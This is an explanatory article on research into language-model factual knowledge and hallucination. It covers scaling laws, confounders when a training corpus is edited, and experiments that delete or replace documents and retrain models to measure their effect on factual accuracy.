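# Scaling laws and controlled changes to training data in research on language-model knowledge and hallucination

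## Hallucination, scaling laws and experiments on training data

A language model is a program that continues text. After developers train it on a very large body of text, the corpus, it can answer questions about people, places and events from memory, without consulting documents. A hallucination here is a false factual claim that the model states as true in such an answer. Some researchers study which properties of a corpus produce hallucinations, and their most direct method is to change the corpus, train a model again and compare the results. Research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of its training text, explains why it is hard to isolate the effect of the change.

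In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). These errors raise the question of whether the training corpus was at fault.

### Three causes of a false answer

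A language model may give a wrong birthday because the training corpus never contained the date, because the model failed to learn it, or because the corpus gave a wrong date that the model repeated. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* and point out that researchers typically cannot tell which cause is at work because they do not know what text the model has seen. Their experiments use a narrower definition of hallucination that covers only cases where the right answer appears verbatim in the training data. A missing fact calls for new text, an unlearned one for more repetition or a larger model, and an error in the corpus for a correction.

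DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, which suggests that it held no firm date for Kalai's birthday. This is weak evidence against a single misprint copied from the web, but it doesn't show whether the date was missing from the training data or the model failed to learn it. As Kalai and colleagues note, each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays and one right one, and no pattern elsewhere in the corpus helps to pick it out. A model without the fact will therefore be wrong almost every time it names a date. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of models' tendency to guess, rather than answer "I don't know", to benchmarks that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

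Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, collected about 150,000 outputs from 14 models and traced some of the false claims back to large public text collections. Their definition of hallucination also covers claims that contradict a document supplied with the question, but the following cases are all answers from memory. When Llama models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was commonly present in C4, a public collection of web pages. By contrast, between 38 and 72 percent of the software package names that models invented, depending on the model, occurred in the text that the researchers searched. Many of these were not plain errors in the source, since a name might belong to a file inside somebody's own project or to a package since withdrawn. When models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely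 occurred in the same document, so false text was an unlikely source.

These figures need some caution because only one of the eight models in the package test, OLMo, has publicly documented training data. The researchers searched C4 as a plausible part of the Llama models' training data, and they searched a collection called OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A name missing from C4 may still have been in Llama's corpus. Developers can check their own data directly. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, the team gathered web pages that were useful for its benchmark questions, confirmed by training that adding them raised factual scores, and then looked for the same pages in the corpus. The team later treated factual web pages as a separate component of the corpus.

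A fact can appear in the corpus too rarely for the model to have had a fair chance to learn it. Training adjusts a model slightly after each batch of text, and a rare fact contributes few adjustments, which later text can overwrite. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on rare facts, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe the expected adjustment as proportional to the fact's frequency. The rarest facts, called monofacts, appear exactly once in the training data.

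False statements remain in training data even after an authority has corrected them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examines European Union law, Internet standards and retracted scientific papers. An EU correction leaves the original publication unchanged and gives the correct wording separately, so a collector who copies the original also copies the error.

Yet a model does not necessarily repeat a false statement from its training corpus. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments in which small models learned from corpora containing each problem twice, once with the right answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the right answer half of the total probability assigned to the right answer and the possible wrong ones. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters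 gave it 59 percent, while models of 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. When the errors followed a rule that a model could learn, the result reversed, and in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters the right answer's share moved from 5 percentage points above one half to 7 points below. Counting true and false statements in a corpus is therefore not enough to predict what a model will state. Finding out how a piece of text affects a model requires changing the text and training again, which Ravichander and colleagues name as the next step after their own search.

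### Pretraining and the loss formula

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives a loss of 2.30. Training changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to lower the average loss. A model's size is its number of parameters, and an epoch is one complete pass over the training data.

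This procedure does not label tokens as true or false. A person's birthday takes up only a few tokens among billions, so a model can fail to retain it with almost no effect on average loss.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss or accuracy from its size, its amount of training data, or both. The most influential one dates from 2022, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

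L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, since nobody can foresee every next word. The term A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β the extra loss that comes from a limited amount of training. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each shrinks. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

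The formula was used to divide a computing budget between model size (N) and training tokens (D). Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation a model twice as large can see only half as many tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one with the lowest loss L, which occurs where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. As the budget grows, N and D should grow at about the same rate as each other, because the two exponents are fairly close. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best split directly from their training curves. They found about 20 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one of 10 billion, which gives the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested the prediction with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which clearly outperformed the four times larger Gopher for the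 same computation.

Later work revised the constants in the Chinchilla formula but still supported the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from one of the original paper's figures and refitted the formula, with E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the printed values less accurate. At Chinchilla's scale, the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the direct estimates, while the refit gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2 percent, and that the ratio stays near 20 under all of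 them. The fitting method is still widely used, although *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes its grid of starting values as entirely heuristic.

The rule is now dated as advice to developers because it gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run.

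### A worked example: removing 30 billion tokens

Suppose a researcher suspects that models learn falsehoods from forum posts, which make up 30 billion of the 100 billion tokens in a corpus. The researcher removes the forum posts and trains a new model of the same size for one epoch on the remaining 70 billion tokens.

With the constants printed in the original paper, the data term B/D^β is 410.7/(100 billion)^0.28, or 0.342, before the cut and 0.377 after it. Predicted loss rises by 0.036. The increase is 0.032 with the unrounded constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found in the paper's source files, and 0.028 with their own refit. Model size doesn't affect the increase, because N is the same before and after the cut and its term cancels.

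For a model of 1 billion parameters, the printed constants give a total loss of about 2.39 before the cut and 2.42 after. The geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct next token therefore drops from 9.2 to 8.9 percent. Shrinking the model from 1 billion to about 750 million parameters would raise the loss by the same amount.

The formula has no term for content, so it predicts the same rise whether the missing 30 billion tokens were forum posts, encyclopedia articles or a random sample of the training data. If the new model then answers fewer factual questions correctly, the researcher might conclude that forum posts had been a source of true facts, when removing any 30 billion tokens could have had a similar effect. The harm from having less text could also hide a real benefit from removing false posts.

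This number is of limited use because Hoffmann and colleagues trained for less than one epoch on a stable mixture of sources, and removing a single source changes that mixture. The formula also does not show how a change in loss affects the number of false answers. It does show that the researcher needs a better comparison, such as a second model trained on the corpus with 30 billion tokens removed at random.

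### What else changes when a corpus changes

Corpus size is only one of several quantities that tend to move together when somebody edits training data. For factual knowledge the important ones are:

- total tokens, the D of the formula;
- the number of distinct facts in the text;
- repetitions per fact, meaning how often the model meets each fact over the whole of training, repeated passes included;
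- tokens per parameter, or D divided by N.

A model's capacity is the amount of factual information that a model of its size can store, usually expressed in bits per parameter. Distinct facts must share this capacity, and Hron and colleagues found that adding more of them can raise the hallucination rate at a fixed model size. Repeating a fact more often, by contrast, helps the model retain it.

Changing the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that comes from one source, can affect how many distinct documents a model sees or how often it sees each one. In Chinchilla's training, Wikipedia supplied 1 percent of the tokens, and the model went through it 3.4 times. News supplied 10 percent, but the collection was so large that the model saw only about a fifth of it. Doubling Wikipedia's share would add no new articles and would raise the number of passes to 6.8. Doubling the share of news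 would mostly add articles that the model had never seen. Both experiments could be described as doubling a source's share, and in both the extra tokens would have to displace text from other sources.

The table follows four common changes, with model size held constant. The deleted source is one whose facts occur nowhere else in the corpus.

| Change | Total tokens | Distinct facts | Repetitions of remaining facts | Tokens per parameter |
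|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a source | fall | fall | same | fall |
| Delete it and reread the rest to restore the total | same | fall | rise | same |
| Delete it and fill the gap with new text | same | depends on the new text | same or rise | same |
| Double the share of a source already read in full, at the expense of one read only in part | same | fall | rise in the favoured source | same |

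Replacing the removed text with new text comes closest to a clean test, provided the new text contains few facts. Changing the model's size to restore the ratio of tokens to parameters does not help, because model size itself affects loss.

### Data interventions and proxy models

A data intervention is a deliberate change to the training data, made to measure its effect on the model. The model trained on the altered data is the counterfactual model, and the researcher compares it with a baseline trained on the original data. A confounder is anything that varies with the supposed cause and could itself produce the effect, as the missing 30 billion tokens could in the forum example. An observational study compares existing models or facts without changing the training data. It costs much less, but the researcher must deal with any confounders the developers happened to create.

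In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2, a model family with public data and code, and kept the amount of text constant by replacing some ordinary training text with their experimental texts. The changes affected 3.7 billion of 210 billion tokens, or 1.8 percent. Bordt and Pawelczyk also describe cost as a severe limit on such work, since the insight from a single project may not justify training a general-purpose model from scratch.

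At 20 tokens per parameter, a model ten times larger needs ten times the tokens, and so a hundred times the computation. The estimate 6 × N × D gives about 1.2 × 10^20 operations for a compute-optimal run at 1 billion parameters and about 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla's run, almost 5,000 times as many. Developers therefore seldom repeat frontier-scale runs, which train models as large as any from leading developers, to answer a research question. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that it is typically feasible to train such models only once, and they had just two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher. A counterfactual model would need a second full run, and checking for chance variation between runs would need several more.

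Researchers therefore experiment on a proxy model, which is small enough to train many times, and try to draw conclusions about a target model, the large one that they care about. Whether those conclusions hold for the target model has to be tested. Even for plain loss, Hoffmann and colleagues found that projections from their smallest models differed from projections from the larger ones. Effects on factual answers can be more abrupt. In the experiments with paired right and wrong answers, models with up to 26 million parameters showed no preference for the right answer, but the model with 86 million parameters did.

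## Deleting the documents about a fact and retraining

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues first observed that existing models' accuracy on a question rises with the number of documents about it. They then deleted the documents about certain facts from a corpus and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest.

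The study measured accuracy and did not count hallucinations separately. It scored an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer. The prompt gave four sample questions with answers, then the test question, and did not tell the model it could decline to answer. Most failures were therefore probably false answers.

### Counting the documents about a fact

Nobody can read hundreds of gigabytes of text to find every statement of a fact, so Kandpal and colleagues used an entity linker, a program that recognises the names of people, places and things and matches each one to an entry in a knowledge base. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of training text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processors. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, and called these the question's relevant documents.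 The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two public collections of factual questions. They dropped any question with no relevant documents, treating the zero count as a likely linking error, so their results do not cover facts missing from the corpus.

A document that mentions Dante and Florence may not state that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by hand on 300 TriviaQA questions, with one relevant document for each. Of these documents, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, another 27 percent contained something related to it, and the remaining 40 percent were of no use.

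Even with this noisy count, accuracy clearly rose with the number of relevant documents in every model tested. The two main families were BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion). The largest BLOOM model's accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25 percent to above 55 percent as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

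### Why the correlation does not prove a cause

Famous entities differ from obscure ones in more than the number of documents about them. Web pages describe Dante in many different wordings, quiz sites include questions about him, and a model can guess his birthplace from the fact that he was a Florentine poet. Questions about obscure people might also be harder.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the last of these explanations on Natural Questions. Human annotators, who could see the necessary text, were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend when given the paragraph that contained the answer. Rare questions are therefore not harder to understand. However, both tests measure reading, and a fact that is easy to read can still be hard to retain, for example because it involves an unusual name.

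The researchers also checked whether an entity's fame alone improves accuracy. Accuracy rises with the number of documents that mention the question's entity, whether or not the answer appears in them. But this correlation disappears among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, which suggests that a well-known name does not help much when the corpus rarely connects it with the answer. This check covers only the rarest facts, where models give few correct answers and any correlation would be hard to see.

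### The deletion experiment

Kandpal and colleagues trained their baseline on C4, a public collection of web pages. They sorted TriviaQA questions into bins by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and sampled 100 questions from each bin. They then deleted every document relevant to any of the sampled questions, about 30 percent of C4, and trained a counterfactual model on the rest.

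Both models did poorly on questions that originally had few relevant documents, and the difference between them was small. The counterfactual model was significantly worse on questions that originally had many. The paper charts the drop in each bin without printing the values, so the result is better read as a ranking of the bins than as a set of measurements. The measurements would also be imprecise because each bin has only 100 questions. If a model's true accuracy is 50 percent, the choice of questions alone gives a standard error of 5 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 7 points if their errors are unrelated, and less if they tend to miss the same questions.

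The retraining comparison is still much better evidence than the correlation, because both models answered the same questions. Differences in wording or difficulty between questions about famous and obscure subjects therefore cannot explain why one model does worse than the other.

The small drop on rare facts is harder to interpret. A model of this size may learn very little from a handful of documents, and a baseline that seldom answers correctly has little accuracy to lose. Deleting the same documents could lower a larger model's accuracy more, since BLOOM's largest model correctly answered a quarter of the questions that had about ten relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues ran the deletion at only one model size, so their result for rare facts may not apply to much larger models.

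Both runs used the same model size and one epoch of training. The number of training tokens fell by about 30 percent, and the number of training steps fell with it. The paper does not mention random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its data, or report any repeated runs. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) later found that repeating a stretch of training gave different results even with the same starting point and the same data in the same order, so some of the difference between any two models is due to chance.

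Kandpal and colleagues acknowledged that the shorter training made the counterfactual model slightly worse overall. To account for this, they looked only at the questions whose documents they had removed. But a generally weaker model will also do worse on those questions, so the measured drop combines the effects of removing the documents and shortening the training. Comparing the results with untouched questions that had similar document counts would have helped to separate the two effects. For example, if accuracy fell by 20 points on the targeted questions and by 3 on the untouched ones, about 17 points would be due to the deleted documents. Nadkarni and colleagues used a control group of untouched questions when they swapped documents within a short stretch of training.

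### What left the corpus with the facts

Nadkarni and colleagues also put the deletion at 30 percent of the corpus, and they warn that removing large sets of documents changes the corpus's word frequencies and subject matter. Nearly all of the deleted text must have come from documents about common facts, because a hundred questions with 1 to 10 relevant documents each account for at most 1,000 documents, while a hundred with 10,000 to 100,000 each account for 1 to 10 million, minus any overlap.

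A smaller experiment could have targeted only facts with fewer than 1,000 relevant documents. These facts fall in the three lowest bins, which together involve at most 111,000 documents. Deleting those documents would have left nearly all of the 305-gigabyte corpus unchanged and so introduced the fewest confounders. But models answer the fewest questions correctly in these bins, so the effect to detect would also have been the smallest.

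Several other things disappeared along with the targeted facts:

- **Other facts in the same documents.** A page about Dante's exile from Florence may also name the pope of the time and the date of the *Divine Comedy*. Two-thirds of the documents that the researchers checked by hand did not contain enough to answer the question, so much of the deleted text probably did not state the targeted fact at all.
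- **Word frequencies.** Deleting pages that mention Dante and Florence makes "Florence" rarer. A model trained on the remaining text may be less inclined to give Florence as an answer to any question, which would lower its accuracy on the Dante question even if it could still work out where he was born.
- **The balance of topics.** Pages that mention both a trivia subject and its answer are probably more often history, news or biography than recipes or product listings. The remaining corpus would then contain proportionally more shopping and cooking.
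- **Distinct text.** The counterfactual model saw about 30 percent less text, and no new text took its place.

### Why the other shares must rise

Deleting the documents on one topic raises every other topic's share of the corpus. Suppose a corpus of 100 billion tokens consists of 30 billion tokens of biographies, 50 billion of product pages and 20 billion of recipes. If a researcher deletes the biographies, product pages go from 50 to 71 percent of the corpus and recipes from 20 to 29 percent. In general, removing a source with share r changes every other share s to s/(1 − r). In this example r is 0.3, so each remaining share grows by 43 percent.

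The researcher can train on the remaining 70 billion tokens, repeat some of them to bring the total back to 100 billion, or add 30 billion tokens of new text. The table shows each option over one epoch's worth of the original corpus. The last row is for a cooking fact that appears 70 times in the recipes, and in the last column the new text is assumed to be biographies of other people.

| | Original corpus | Train on less | Repeat the rest | Fill with new biographies |
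|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read in training | 100 billion | 70 billion | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Distinct tokens | 100 billion | 70 billion | 70 billion | 100 billion |
| Share of product pages | 50% | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| Share of recipes | 20% | 29% | 29% | 20% |
| Times the model meets the cooking fact | 70 | 70 | about 100 | 70, plus any mentions in the new text |

Kandpal and colleagues trained on less data after deleting documents, which shortens training and changes the proportions of the data that remains. Having fewer facts to store could partly offset the harm this does to the model.

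Repeating the remaining documents keeps training the same length as before the deletion, but the model is then trained on the remaining facts about 1.43 times as often. Kandpal and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that more passes over a smaller corpus might help models memorise facts. If so, accuracy would rise on questions whose documents were kept, and comparing them with the targeted questions would overstate the harm from the deletion.

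New text can restore both the length of training and the balance of topics, but only if it resembles what the researcher deleted. Adding more recipes and product pages would keep the total at 100 billion tokens but leave the topics just as unbalanced. New biographies would add new facts and may bring back the deleted ones. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for TriviaQA questions in ROOTS and the Pile, two separately collected corpora, and found a rank correlation of 0.96 between the counts. Facts that are common in one corpus thus tend to be common in another, so the researcher would have to search the new text for the deleted facts as carefully as the old.

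### Comparing with a random deletion

A researcher can also leave the deleted documents unreplaced and compare the result with a random deletion of the same size, as in the forum example. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, using a model of 572 million parameters. They took a model trained on English, continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, and tested it in Persian on 500 facts, each with one right answer and four plausible wrong ones.

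| Persian training text | Share removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None (the English model) | – | 26.0% |
| Full corpus | – | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% |

Deleting every mention of the subjects lowered the score by 14.2 points, while deleting a similar amount of unrelated text made no measurable difference. This supports the view of Kandpal and colleagues that the drop in their experiment was caused more by the missing documents than by the smaller volume of text. The support is indirect because Kandpal and colleagues deleted almost four times as large a share and trained their model from scratch. The random deletion of unrelated text also favoured the tested facts, because Oji and colleagues kept every sentence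 that mentioned a tested subject or answer. This made the evidence for those facts about 8 percent more concentrated in the remaining text. Deleting text at random from the whole corpus would have removed some of that evidence too.

In the same experiment, removing only the sentences that mention both subject and answer was not enough, and Oji and colleagues suspect that the model learned the connection from neighbouring sentences. Deleting whole documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did, avoids this problem but removes more unrelated text. In another version, Oji and colleagues replaced the sentences about each subject with neutral ones that kept the name but none of the tested facts. Accuracy fell to 28.0 percent, lower than after outright deletion. The neutral sentences restored only about 0.25 of the 5.1 billion missing tokens, so this version tested the effect of their content, not of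 the amount of text. Text that looks neutral may therefore affect accuracy. Oji and colleagues suggest that the repetitive sentences gave the model a shallow representation of each name, or that the duplication itself was harmful.

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of grammar, controlled the comparison much more tightly. The researchers trained models of about 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then retrained them after deleting 60,000 sentences, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, that they estimated to be important for a given grammatical rule. For comparison, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and with similarly common words. Each retrained model had the same starting values, data order and training settings as its baseline, and they repeated the experiment with five baselines.

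For all 15 rules and all five baselines, deleting the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting the random ones, by a median of about 12 points. Dai and colleagues also checked that the effect was specific to each rule, and found that deleting the sentences selected for a rule lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for sentences selected for another rule. These results concern grammar in very small models and provide little evidence about facts, but the design would also work for facts, though it would require several more full training runs.

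### A forecast about model size

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size. A straight line accounted for 98 percent of the variation in accuracy between the models (R² = 0.98). By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than one quintillion (10^18) parameters to match the accuracy of humans or of a strong system trained for the task. In their introduction they mention one quadrillion, a thousand times fewer, and they note that the required size depends on the models and questions used.

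The close fit only weakly supports such a long extrapolation. The BLOOM models span about 2.5 powers of ten in size, and the extension from 176 billion to 10^18 parameters covers nearly seven more. All of the models learned from the same corpus, so the line shows the effect of size alone. Kandpal and colleagues considered larger corpora separately and expected that even five times as much data would usually bring small gains. At the rate of 10 points per tenfold increase in relevant documents, a fivefold increase would add about 7 points, if the correlation is causal.

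Newer measurements cast doubt on the 2022 forecast. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports an S-shaped curve that is straight only in its middle range. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the share of rare facts for which the three strongest models failed to recall any accepted answer was below 3 percent, although the questions differed from those used in 2022.

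## Replaying part of a training run with altered documents

Deleting documents from a whole corpus requires a full training run for each test, and it shortens training unless the researcher adds new text. In *Rewriting History*, first posted in October 2025, Nadkarni and colleagues avoid both problems by repeating only a short stretch of an existing run with some of its documents replaced. They start from a copy of the partly trained model saved just before that stretch. The altered model and its baseline therefore share all earlier training and are trained on the same amount of text in the repeated stretch.

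### How the replay works

To replay part of a training run, a researcher needs checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training, and the optimizer state for each one. The optimizer is the program that updates the parameters, and its state holds running averages from earlier updates that affect the size of the next ones. The researcher also needs the training documents in their original order. OLMo 2, the open model family that Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained, comes with all of these.

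Nadkarni and colleagues used the OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For the larger model they started from the published checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000, where a step is one update of the parameters. They trained the smaller model from scratch for 10,000 steps, in the original document order, so that they could save a checkpoint every 500 steps. The procedure then runs as follows:

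1. Test the model at successive checkpoints to find out when it learns each fact. A fact counts as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answers correctly and goes on doing so at every later checkpoint tested.
2. Choose a stretch of training, and select the facts that the model learned by the end of it and that have matching documents within it.
3. Replace the matching documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch. For over 96 percent of documents, the replacement had exactly the same number of tokens.
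4. Restore the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, with its optimizer state and learning-rate schedule, and train over the altered documents.
5. Compare the result with reruns over the original documents.

This tests whether removing documents suppresses learning. Nadkarni and colleagues also tried the reverse, moving documents forward from the next stretch of training to see whether the model would learn their facts sooner. They applied the same procedure to gender bias.

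The replacements match the originals in length, so the other documents keep their places and the number of training steps stays the same. The balance of topics still shifts because the new documents cover different subjects.

### Removing documents that mention both names

The main experiment used ParaRel, a collection of facts that each link a subject to an object, such as "Picasa is a product of Google" or "Fumihiko Maki is a citizen of Japan". The model received the beginning of each statement as a question and ranked a list of candidate answers by probability. Nadkarni and colleagues used 12 types of relation on which both models did better than chance.

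They identified matching documents in two ways. The narrow method selected documents that contain both the subject and the object, as Kandpal and colleagues had done, but it searched for the exact names instead of using an entity linker. The broad method selected every document that contains either name. They repeated each training run five times.

| Model and steps | Facts tested | Replaced when both names occur (documents / tokens) | Replaced when either name occurs (documents / tokens) |
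|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 1,500–2,000 | 116–121 | 2.9% / 6.1% | 24.0% / 37.3% |
| 1 billion, 2,500–3,000 | 362–367 | 4.7% / 8.5% | 35.0% / 50.4% |
| 7 billion, 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% / 4.7% | 43.7% / 53.4% |
| 7 billion, 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% / 1.0% | 17.3% / 28.2% |

Replacing the documents that contained both names lowered accuracy on the selected facts in all four stretches, but the models still learned most of what they had learned before. Accuracy remained 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the most common answer for each relation. If the models had learned the facts only from these documents, accuracy should have fallen to that baseline. Replacing every document that contained either name suppressed learning completely for both models in every stretch.

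The method changed at most 8.5 percent of the tokens and barely altered the distribution of words. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for entirely different ones, was between 0.003 and 0.017. The observed fall in accuracy, though small, therefore probably comes from the loss of documents about the facts. In a further test, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that expressed the same type of relation between other names, such as a different person's citizenship, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. Evidently, other examples of the relation did not make up for the loss of text about the particular pair of names.

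The broad method has a strong effect that is harder to interpret. Many of the answers in ParaRel are countries, large companies or languages, so a search for documents that contain "Canada", "Google" or "English" selects a large part of the web. In two of the four stretches, the replacement covered more than half of all tokens. As with "Florence" in the deletion experiment, the missing names may become less likely as answers to any question. Nadkarni and colleagues present this version as a way to find the lowest accuracy that removal could produce, and they leave open whether a smaller change would have the same effect. One smaller change would be to remove only the text that mentions the subject, as Oji and colleagues did.

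Facts that survived the narrow removal must have had support from somewhere else. The most obvious source is earlier training, because the restored checkpoint already contained whatever the model had learned in its first 1,500 to 3,000 steps. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Denmark", and at the start of the stretch the model gave it a probability of 20 percent and "Sweden" 22 percent. The fact would count as unlearned, yet a very small improvement from any source would put "Denmark" first. Nadkarni and colleagues also mention, as possible sources, chains of statements across several documents and documents about other names that the model represents in a similar way.

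Moving documents earlier in training also had the expected effect. Documents from the following stretch that contained both names replaced 1.3 to 9.9 percent of the original documents. This raised accuracy well above the majority baseline on facts the model would otherwise have learned later. Accuracy did not reach 100 percent, although the original model had learned all of these facts by the next checkpoint.

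### Two search methods for harder questions

Many factual questions are not about a relation between two named entities. For example, "What doesn't eliminate waste?", with plants, mushrooms, bacteria and robots as the options, contains no entity to look up. For such questions, Nadkarni and colleagues used three collections of four-option multiple-choice questions: SciQ and OpenBookQA, which cover science, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

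The researchers compared two ways of finding relevant documents, both using the question and its correct answer as the search query. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rarer words more weight. Dense retrieval converts the query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how similar their lists are to the query's. The models that produce these lists are trained to give similar ones for questions and the passages that answer them. For each question, the researchers replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents with low-scoring ones. Replacing 2,000 made very little difference in preliminary tests. The table gives accuracy averaged over three runs.

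| Questions and model | Original documents | After BM25 replacement | After dense-retrieval replacement | Tokens replaced (BM25 / dense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 18.9% / 10.3% |
| SciQ, 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 26.0% / 14.3% |
| OpenBookQA, 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 5.1% / 3.2% |
| OpenBookQA, 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 8.4% / 5.1% |
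| MMLU, 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 17.9% / 10.9% |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 16.0% / 9.7% |

Every replacement lowered accuracy, but none lowered it to the majority baseline of 25 to 28 percent. BM25 had the larger effect in all six comparisons, which would suggest it is better at finding the documents that matter.

However, BM25 replaced more text each time, even though both methods selected the same number of documents per question. On SciQ with the smaller model, BM25 lowered accuracy by 41.5 points while replacing 18.9 percent of the tokens, or 2.2 points per percent of tokens replaced. Dense retrieval lowered it by 30.4 points while replacing 10.3 percent, or 3.0 points per percent. By this measure, dense retrieval had the larger effect in four of the six comparisons, although the difference was tiny in one of them. The measure is crude, because replacing twice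 as much text may not do twice as much harm, but it makes the ranking of the two methods uncertain.

The low-scoring replacements create a second difficulty because they are the documents least like the questions. A replay with the SciQ questions removes up to a quarter of the tokens and substitutes text that probably has little to do with science. Accuracy on science questions could then fall because the model saw less science overall, even if the specific documents for each question didn't matter.

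Results in the other direction varied more. On SciQ questions that the models had not yet learned, moving documents with high BM25 scores forward raised accuracy from 20.4 to 47.1 percent for the smaller model and from 11.9 to 59.4 percent for the larger. With dense retrieval, the smaller model gained only 0.7 points on MMLU, and its accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by 1.6 points.

### Why a search can miss the documents that teach a fact

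Nadkarni and colleagues checked the quality of their matches by giving GPT-5 the 20 highest-scoring documents for each question from the experiments with the smaller model. The search for both names produces no scores, so they took 20 of its documents at random. GPT-5 judged that 9.8 to 61.3 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and that 39.8 to 91.8 percent were at least on a related topic, depending on the question set and the method. BM25 found relevant documents more often than dense retrieval in every question set, and on ParaRel it did about as well as the search for both names.

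These judgments are approximate. One of the researchers judged a smaller sample by hand, and agreement with GPT-5 was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). For the question "What do herpetologists study?", with the answer "Reptiles and amphibians", GPT-5 accepted a careers page whose printed excerpt mentions only reptiles and snakes. The check also covered only the top 20 of the 1,000 documents the researchers replaced for each question, and those further down the list are probably less relevant.

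One MMLU question, which requires knowing that squeezing an air-filled party balloon increases its density, shows how a word search can go wrong. BM25 selected a description of a home-made musical instrument with a balloon and squeaking toys, because it contains words such as "squeeze", "air" and "balloon". A textbook passage stating that a gas becomes denser under compression might teach the model the answer without mentioning a balloon, but BM25 would give it a much lower score. Dense retrieval is meant to find relevant passages despite such differences in wording, but its matches were worse overall.

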